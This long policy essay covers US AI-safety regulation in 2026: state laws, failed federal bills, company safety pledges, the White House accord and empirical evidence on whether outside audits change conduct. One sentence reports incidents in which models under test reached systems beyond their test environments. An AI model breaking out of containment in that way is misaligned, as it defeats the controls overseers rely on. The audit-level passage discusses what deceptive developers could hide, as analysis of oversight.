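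Later that month, after Dario Amodei and other industry leaders called for slower development, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). DuPont's part in the ozone treaty suggests that companies sometimes welcome strict rules, though perhaps only rules they expect to survive better than their rivals.

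Wanting rivals to follow the same rules explains Anthropic's support for SB 53 quite well. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the law would require little new from it and would make less careful rivals publish one too. Anthropic may also have thought the law was good for the public, and its support doesn't show which reason mattered more.

OpenAI may also have wanted *national* rules because a federal law might override state laws. Complying with the existing state laws together is not much of a burden. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized". The greater benefit of an override would be protection from whatever a fourth state might require. This explanation would look much weaker if OpenAI backed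 a federal law that left stricter state laws in place.

Public pressure is also a plausible explanation, since OpenAI made its call less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face. A developer can look responsible at little expected cost by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass. If the law would cost the developer $100 million, and the developer's support would raise the chance of passage from 5 to 7 per cent, the expected cost of that support is $2 million. A developer's reaction to a specific bill with outside audits would be better evidence of its motives than a general call for regulation. All of these explanations fit the timing of OpenAI's call, and the company may well have had more than one motive.

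### The federal bills that stalled

Legislators in Washington tried several ways to create a legal duty in September 2026. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance a bill requiring any advanced model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch", a means of shutting it down. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

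Senator Mark Warner's attempt to pass mandatory federal safety reviews also failed that month because of a Republican objection. Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that Warner would keep pressing for the bill. It had not become law by December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. A single objection is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for either bill.

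Senators with more influence over the chamber's agenda were negotiating a broader law. Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test models and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model it considered unsafe and would override state AI laws.

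This would have reached a holdout much more effectively than a fine. But Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. Trump suggested he would not sign new rules anyway. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to WLRN, the bill would have the government license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties. A developer could not treat such an order as an ordinary business expense, as it might a $3 million fine.

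The November elections improved the chances of a law but did not make one likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring saw support in both parties for frontier safety rules but called the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

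### Federal attempts to override state laws

While Congress debated new duties, the Trump administration tried to remove some that states had already created. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal regulation overrides certain state laws where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these actions is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law.

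The administration can still influence states without that power. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it before any court had ruled. In Utah, the White House told a legislative leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Companies and officials can therefore fight a legal duty before or after it passes, much as they can lobby against a voluntary standard.

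Only Congress could clearly override the state laws, and its members disagree about how. A June House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the suspension. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed a "floor", which would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one.

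If only a legal duty reaches developers who refuse oversight, a national duty is better than a patchwork of state laws, provided it is at least as strong as the laws it replaces. A federal law that ended Illinois's audit requirement and required developers only to publish policies would leave holdouts with less oversight than they face now. Illinois already lets developers comply by following designated federal requirements instead of the state's own, if the federal ones include equivalent audits.

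### Objections to compulsion

Paul opposed the kill switch, arguing that Congress did not yet understand the technology well enough to impose broad rules on it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study would cause more delay. Paul's prescription example is a good argument for limiting a law to frontier models, as the three states did, but a weaker one against regulating those models.

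Officials may also lack the skill to examine a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues, who would rather not rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, propose private auditors overseen by a non-profit "auditor of auditors". The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The law would then require the examination, but officials would not have to carry it out. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as safe enough, and the state laws mostly leave that to developers.

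Laws can also become outdated quickly. If the computing needed to achieve the same abilities halved each year, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ after three years, and its developer would fall outside all three laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only legislators can change them. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, so an annual audit could miss a great deal.

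The worry that technology moves faster than law is also a reason not to freeze state law, since legislators would need to be able to amend it quickly. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said "three years is a lifetime in AI" when he criticised federal plans to suspend state rules.

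Moving abroad would not free a developer from the state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means practically every major developer in the world. To avoid the laws, a company would have to give up its customers in California, New York and Illinois, which is a strong deterrent for a company that sells subscriptions. But a legal duty only weakly deters a foreign developer that publishes its models for free download and has no American assets, because a court could fine it and be unable to collect.

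Critics also fear that large companies will write the rules to suit themselves. The fear that they will use the rules to burden small rivals is less convincing, because the revenue threshold exempts those rivals from the heaviest duties. The fear that they will keep the rules weak is more plausible. California's legislators dropped compulsory audits while business groups were opposing the bill, though that does not prove the groups were responsible. But companies have at least as much influence over voluntary standards, and Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the White House accord himself. When legislators weaken a bill, outsiders can see what was removed by comparing the published drafts.

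The most troubling objection is that a company forced to comply may do so only on paper, which Calcott (2010) called cosmetic compliance. A reluctant developer could hire a consultant to write its framework, appoint a safety officer with no authority and carry on as before. Short and Toffel's study of American factories gives some reason to worry, since factories that promised to regulate themselves under an explicit threat were less likely to follow through. They did better under close surveillance. This favours the Illinois law over the other two because it has an outsider check the developer every year.

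Employees can also expose developers that comply only on paper. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who work on catastrophic risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The provision does not list outside evaluators among the protected recipients of reports, although two of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 believed they were dismissed because of their communications with evaluators.

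## Whether AI developers have kept their voluntary promises

By the end of 2024, the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments could show, on average, that they had kept about half of their promises. Wang and colleagues, who scored the companies, found that OpenAI had published evidence for 25 of the 30 yes-or-no indicators and Apple for only 4. No law required any of this, so half is more than a sceptic might expect. But companies tended to do best on promises that were easy to keep, and they earned some of their points for things they would probably have done anyway.

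### The record to the end of 2024

Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each, and backed each score with a source and a quotation. They used only what the companies had published, not leaks or newspaper investigations. Their first scores agreed in 363 cases, about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest in discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. If two researchers with the same documents disagree a quarter of the time about whether a company kept a promise, the company can often plausibly claim that it did.

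The mean score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it signed only in July 2024 and had less than six months to produce evidence.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking audio and images made by AI | 92% | Many companies got full marks because they made no such models |
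| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements giving US government testers access to their models |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Half of the companies documented any testing by outsiders |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it had helped citizens understand AI |
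| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Customers want to know what a model can do before they buy it, so every company had a commercial reason to report its model's capabilities. Few customers ask whether a developer monitors its staff for theft, and in their discussion Wang and colleagues credited only Anthropic with a programme for doing so.

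The score for protecting model weights is less certain than the others. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. They list Palantir's score as zero in one part of the study and 100 per cent in another, which would account exactly for the difference. Since they also write that no company got full marks, 17 per cent is probably right. Correcting the score would lower the overall mean by less than one percentage point.

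### What a score of zero means

A company that guards its weights perfectly but publishes nothing about it scores zero, the same as one that leaves them unprotected. The scores therefore measure what companies can show in public, which may be quite different from what they do. A company that kept 24 of the 30 promises but documented only 12 would score 40 per cent, lower than the 50 per cent for a company that kept and documented 15.

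Companies can fairly object to this, because only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. Withholding some information is also sensible, since a detailed description of a company's security could help someone break in. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, a magazine investigation in 2024 found some progress on cybersecurity and on guarding against disloyal staff. But it relied on the companies' own brief answers to a journalist.

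Still, there is a good case for scoring a company zero when it discloses nothing. The companies made their promises publicly, partly to earn public trust, and the White House set up no other way to check whether they kept them. If researchers gave credit for undocumented work, they would have to take each company's word for it. For each weight-security indicator, at least one company met it, so it must be possible to disclose something useful without showing thieves how to steal the weights.

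The method can also give companies too many points, so the scores are not reliable even as a minimum. A company that makes no audio or image models gets all four points for marking such content, and every company got a point for belonging to a US government consortium on AI safety. A company could get 5 points out of 30, or 17 per cent, without doing anything else, which is more than Apple scored. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

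Companies also sometimes overstated their compliance. Meta claimed that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but it had promised to share more than the public gets. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws without saying whether the rewards covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments, so critics at least know where to look.

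### Whether signing changed what companies did

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. These differences do not prove that signing early or joining the Forum made companies behave better.

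These are nearly the same result, because the July signatories were the Forum's six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37 per cent, below the average for the September group, even though it signed in July, as OpenAI did. One company is weak evidence, but its score is a reason to doubt that signing early made much difference by itself.

The leading developers also had more money, larger safety teams and more to publish before anyone asked them to sign. The White House probably approached them first for some of the same reasons. Both groups had at least 15 months to produce evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments suited the first group's business better. Some September signatories mostly did not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them. The Forum may have helped its members somewhat by publishing guidance on keeping such commitments,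 but companies that already cared about safety were also more likely to join.

Wang and colleagues cannot estimate what signing changed because they have neither the companies' scores from before July 2023 nor the scores of similar companies that never signed. They recommend that signatories report, six months after making a promise, what they have done differently because of it.

The record also stops three weeks before President Trump returned to office, too early to test whether companies became less careful once federal regulation looked unlikely. Before his return, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to the commitments, and only some said yes. Inflection said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Those two had scored about twice as high as Inflection, so a company's willingness to repeat a promise is a poor guide to how well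 it has kept it.

### The Seoul promise and the pledges to pause

The Seoul commitments are better evidence that a promise can change conduct, because they had a deadline. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a frontier safety policy by the next international summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI met the deadline, and xAI had published a draft by then. Mistral and Zhipu were among the companies that missed the deadline.

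Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published policies before they signed the Seoul commitments, so those policies were not a result of signing. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the summit that served as the deadline. They might eventually have written policies without a deadline, but it is hard to believe that three companies chose the same fortnight by chance. Anyone could check whether a company had published a policy, whereas outsiders could not check most of the promises made to the White House.

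Publishing a policy is much easier than following it when it becomes expensive. The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to a panel of reviewers described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The Seoul text makes no exception for a developer whose rivals carry on, but each company sets its own thresholds and can stay within the text by raising them.

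Anthropic's change drew particular attention because its Responsible Scaling Policy had been a model for other developers. Anthropic had pledged in the policy to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic reasoned, plausibly, that a careful developer that stops alone leaves the field to less careful ones. In the earlier example of six developers, a careful one had a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe and a careless one 10 per cent. If only one of the six is careful, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 41.5 per cent. If the careful developer stops, the chance falls only to 41.0 per cent, and it could easily rise again if the others hire its staff and win its customers.

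But the old pledge applied only when Anthropic's own safeguards were inadequate, and the argument for continuing is weakest in that situation because Anthropic would not be the careful developer in the example. If its risk were also 10 per cent, the total would be 46.9 per cent, and stopping would lower it by nearly six percentage points instead of half a point.

A pledge that depends on having a lead applies least when the race is close. If three developers are within two months of each other and each has promised to pause only if it is six months ahead, none of them has to pause, however dangerous their models become. Panel members called the changes "moving the goalposts" and said they had undermined safety policies across the industry. Each company that weakens its pledge gives the others a better excuse to weaken theirs.

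In Anthropic's defence, it rewrote its policy openly, so outsiders could compare the two versions. Keeping the pledge on paper while ignoring it in practice would have been worse, even though it would have looked better. Later that year, Anthropic also gave outside evaluators much more access, which made its conduct easier to examine even as it loosened its own limits. If a model is dangerous, this access is a poor substitute for pausing, but it makes outsiders more likely to discover the danger.

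### The index of July 2026

The panel's finding comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six categories, such as risk assessment, safety policies and information sharing. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. The table compares grades with decisions on the European Union's code of practice for the six companies whose decisions appear in earlier sections.

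| Company | EU code for general-purpose AI | Overall score (A = 4.0) | Overall grade | Grade for safety policies | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | Signed | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | Declined | 1.32 | D+ | C− | Yes |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | 0.65 | F | D | No |
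| Mistral | Signed | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Meta refused the code but still ranked above two companies that had accepted its safety chapter, scoring higher than both in five of the six categories. All three got an F in the sixth, existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could escape human control. Their order would therefore stay the same if a reader who thinks such fears are exaggerated left that category out.

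The ranking also changed while the signatures stayed the same. According to Axios, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place since the previous edition, in the winter of 2025, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both companies had made their decisions on the code by that winter, so those decisions cannot explain the changes in rank.

These scores are good evidence that a signature is a poor guide to a company's overall safety record. The five companies that accepted at least the safety chapter average 1.59, a little more than Meta, but they range from near the top of the list to the very bottom. The scores are much weaker evidence about whether the code improves conduct. Mistral might have scored even lower if it had not signed, and Meta might have scored higher if it had. The reviewers were also grading companies' practices in general, many of which the code does not cover.

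Part of Meta's advantage may come from completing the survey, which xAI and Mistral did not do, although the reviewers relied mainly on public documents. As in the study by Wang and colleagues, a company that discloses little may get a lower grade than it deserves. Mistral told Axios that the index penalised open models. Its customers can adapt those models and add their own safety controls, which a reviewer looking only at Mistral would miss. That is a fair point about risks that depend on how a customer uses a model, but it does not explain Mistral's F for its safety policies, since a developer can test a model before releasing it.

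The institute advocates strict rules for AI, which gives it a reason to show that voluntary ones are failing. In proposals to the Trump administration, the Future of Life Institute (2025) called for mandatory off-switches and a ban on AI with superhuman powers of persuasion. The panel included prominent researchers who share its fears, among them Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The choice of indicators and the line between a C and a D depend on the graders' judgement.

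That makes the index a weak basis for giving the whole industry low marks. A reviewer who thought the danger was smaller could give the same companies Bs for the same conduct. The ranking of the companies is more reliable, because a general fear of AI should lower everyone's grade and gives no obvious reason to favour Meta over Mistral, except perhaps through the reviewers' views on open models. Claims about particular documents are more reliable still, because anyone can compare two versions of a safety policy to see whether a pledge has gone, whatever the critic's motives.

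### What the White House accord says

Two months after the index came out, six companies made a new set of promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised four layers of control, according to the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
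- an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from these teams and auditors and oversee repairs.

The words about hacking responded to recent accidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At least three of the companies were therefore promising to prevent something they had already failed to prevent.

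The 2023 signatories made a similar promise about their safety teams, and only 2 of the 16 could show that they had kept it. The new wording is better because it gives the team a definite job, but the team may still have too little authority, since the accord does not let it delay a launch. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

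The accord contains no penalty and puts no federal agency in charge of supervising compliance, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. President Trump suggested that the companies would supervise compliance themselves, telling reporters, "They're really going to be policing each other" (quoted in Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

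The accord gives the companies almost no way to check on or punish one another. Google cannot inspect OpenAI's controls, choose its auditor or read the auditor's report, and it has no agreed way to punish OpenAI for cheating. The companies promised only to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Chemical companies in Responsible Care held many such meetings but still did not cut pollution faster than other companies.

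The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that even the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A developer's lawyers may therefore advise it to share less at the meetings than the other developers need to know.

A company that ignores its promise might still face legal action under laws unrelated to the accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the companies' public promises. The commission can act against businesses that deceive their customers, and a developer that advertises an outside audit it never had would be an obvious target. A developer that hired a weak auditor would be much harder to pursue, because it would have done what it said. Londono considers the accord a positive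 step in many ways, and writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers self-regulation to new rules.

Duball notes that Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, does, however, help lead the administration's new AI task force. For now, a signatory has more reason to fear private lawsuits than federal action over the accord.

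### The dates set in December

The accord had no deadlines. Officials set some when they met the signatories on 3 December 2026, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). The statement uses different verbs for different steps.

| Step | Date | How the White House described it |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
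| Announce a process for introducing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim" |

Deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. If a company has not named an auditor by January, journalists can ask why. But the definite promises mostly cover preparation. A company can hire an auditor on 31 December without giving it any work, and can announce a process for introducing controls long before the controls exist. The White House gave no date for the first completed audit.

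The steps are also in an odd order. The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so it may begin work without knowing what the company will require of its own controls. This could be useful if the company asks the auditor what the standards should include, but less so if the auditor then has to judge standards it helped write.

The board committee's review is the only step that the companies merely aim to complete on time. Under the accord, the committee receives the auditor's findings and makes sure that managers act on them. Until it meets, an auditor who finds a serious fault may have nobody to tell except the managers responsible for it. Even if the committee meets on time, it could have few findings to review, because an auditor hired on the last day of December would have had only a month to examine the company.

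### Who chooses the auditor and who reads the findings

The accord does not name an auditor, so each company chooses its own. It also does not require a particular method of testing, according to Kumari in *US AI accord*. The auditor reports to the board committee. The text quoted in the press does not require anyone to show the findings to the government, the other signatories or the public, so a signatory could keep every promise in the accord without telling outsiders anything new.

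After signing the accord, which promises an external audit of AI models, Trump seemed to doubt that outsiders could do one. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. The audit will be the weakest part of the accord if he is right, but if outsiders can do it, the government could ask to see the results.

The most detailed criticism of the audit clause is in *Schellman CEO* by Desai (2026), who sells audits. Desai argues that the accord does not say who is qualified to assess a developer, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review, or exclude the riskiest parts of its work from the audit, and customers could mistake the favourable report for a general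 endorsement.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit if the accord required assessors to have formal qualifications. The gap she describes is still real. Two of her remedies, publishing the scope of each assessment and disclosing the assessor's other business with the developer, would not favour her firm over its competitors. Her case for accreditation deserves more caution, because requiring it could shut out small research groups that understand frontier models well but have never gone through accreditation.

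Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on internet policy at Harvard, rejects the whole approach. He told NPR, as quoted by Duball, that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the harm. He has no obvious commercial interest in the answer. A company that can be sued for harm may have more reason to find its own faults early, though, so an audit could complement the liability he wants.

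The accord's sponsors could make compliance easier to check by adopting the six-month report that Wang and colleagues recommend, which would be due at the end of March 2027. Each company would name its auditor, describe what the auditor was allowed to see and list the changes the company had made since signing. Neither the accord nor the December statement provides for such a report.

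## Whether outside examination changes conduct

Six companies promised to hire auditors under the White House accord, and Illinois will also require auditors. They are worth having only if they change how developers behave. The best evidence on this comes from factories and other workplaces, where researchers could measure the results independently. It suggests that outside examination can improve conduct even in companies that did not ask for it, but that an examiner who depends on the company for work may achieve very little.

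### Auditors who depended on the polluter

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the regulator for two years, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, factories no longer chose their auditors. Auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers remeasured some of the chimneys to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

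Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest relative to the usual differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

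Both groups had outside auditors throughout, so the experiment measures the effect of better audits rather than of having audits at all. The number of audits alone would have wrongly suggested that the old system was working.

The changes could reinforce each other. Suppose that reporting a violation honestly costs an auditor $1,000 in future work, while getting caught in a lie costs him $5,000. Lying pays unless the chance of a second measurement is above 20 per cent. If the factory can neither choose nor pay him, honesty no longer costs him $1,000, and even an occasional second measurement is enough to keep him honest. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, they could not tell how much each contributed.

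The auditors reported to a regulator that could order a factory to close, so their findings could have an effect without being published. When an AI auditor reports only to the developer's board, no regulator with that power sees the findings, so publishing them matters more.

Examining companies more often may not help much if the examiners look in the wrong places. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, describes another experiment in Gujarat. The regulator doubled the rate of inspection at some factories by adding randomly assigned visits, but these factories complied only slightly better. Officials already had a fair idea of which factories were the worst, and the random visits found few extreme polluters.

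### Inspections that employers did not request

California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not.

Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

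This is the best evidence here on unwilling companies, because the employers did not volunteer. Random selection also largely removes the doubts about who joins that weaken studies of voluntary programmes. If inspected employers had merely discouraged workers from reporting injuries, total costs would probably not have fallen proportionally more than the number of injuries, because the injuries workers can most easily hide are small and cost little.

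The study doesn't show why injuries fell. Inspectors could point out a hazard that the employer had missed, and they could fine the employer for it. An examiner who couldn't issue fines might have had less effect.

### Plants that paid for a certificate

ISO 14001, the environmental standard with paid outside audits, provides evidence on companies that chose to be examined. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied 3,709 American facilities covered by air pollution law, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They used regulators' records to measure how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in violation of the law, so a lenient auditor could not directly improve the result.

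Certification was estimated to reduce the time a facility spent out of compliance by about 7 per cent of the year, or 25 days. Before statistical adjustment, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from adjusting for the kinds of facilities that joined.

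These adjustments assume, among other things, that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by influencing whether it seeks certification. In defense of this assumption, Potoski and Prakash argue that American rules mostly specify equipment and procedures rather than amounts of pollution. Their argument is reasonable, but a plant with more pollution to control may also have more chances to break the rules. They got similar results with other statistical methods, though none of these can replace random assignment.

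Facilities that had always complied and those that never had were the least likely to join, each with about a 1 per cent chance, compared with 1.8 per cent for a facility that had been out of compliance half the time. If AI audits attract a similar group, voluntary examination will mostly reach developers that have something to improve and some interest in improving it, and will often miss the most careless.

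Potoski and Prakash also tested the idea that legal exposure keeps American companies away from audits. About 25 states gave some legal protection to companies that promptly disclosed and corrected violations their audits had found. If fear of the courts was the main obstacle, facilities in those states should have been more likely to seek certification, but there was no significant difference. This weakens the legal explanation for America's low number of certificates but does not refute it, because the federal environmental agency opposed such protection and companies may not have trusted the states' promises.

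Facilities in states with these protections were out of compliance for about an extra 6 per cent of the year. States with many violators may have been more likely to pass such laws, so the protections may not have caused the violations. The result is still a reason to be careful about getting a developer's consent by promising that nobody will use the findings against it.

The outside audit's contribution is less clear. Potoski and Prakash suggest that it stopped companies from deliberately neglecting their promises, a view that came up repeatedly in their interviews with managers and regulators. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had similar management practices but no required outside audit, and its members did not pollute less than comparable companies. That comparison supports the suggestion, though one study measured violations and the other measured emissions.

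Certified plants paid their auditors, as the Gujarat factories did, but still seem to have behaved better. One possible reason is that regulators inspected the American plants separately, so a flattering audit gave them little protection. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the certificate would work as well under weaker regulation, which many AI developers face.

### What an auditor can see inside an AI company

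No comparable study has measured whether audits make AI developers safer. Researchers have instead tried to specify how much an audit must cover to be credible. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company says at the lowest level and could detect deliberate deception at the highest.

| Level | Length of audit | What the auditor sees | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | What a developer could still hide |
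|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; selected internal documents; interviews with key staff | Already feasible | Abilities that take skill to uncover; gaps between documents and practice; secret models |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | Samples of training and testing records; some of the model's inner workings; past incidents; staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
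| 3, high | Several years | Every model in full; any process or decision; relevant internal messages as staff send them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all computing hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent audit teams | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of yet |

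A level 1 auditor can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks and can notice a written policy that plainly contradicts what the company does. But if the company says it applies the same policy to every model, the auditor mostly has to take its word. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and reads the records of a launch decision to see whether managers followed their rules. This should catch carelessness and selective use of good results, but the auditor still assumes the company is not actively lying.

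Levels 3 and 4 are for situations in which that assumption is too risky. At level 3, the company is no longer allowed to pay the auditor, and an oversight body can inspect the audit itself. These conditions resemble the changes in Gujarat, but Brundage and colleagues apply them only to audits that were not yet feasible in early 2026. They ask for much less independence in the audits developers could have had at that time.

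They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A large developer could afford any of these. The obstacles to the higher levels are more technical than financial, and also include how much of its work a company is willing to open up.

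Examiners need at least a level 3 audit for a developer that wants to mislead them, but the audits that were ready in January 2026 worked best on developers that cooperated.

### Accepting examination without being constrained by it

A developer can let outsiders assess it and still ensure that they never stop it from doing anything. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Control over any one of these can be enough to keep an assessment from constraining the developer.

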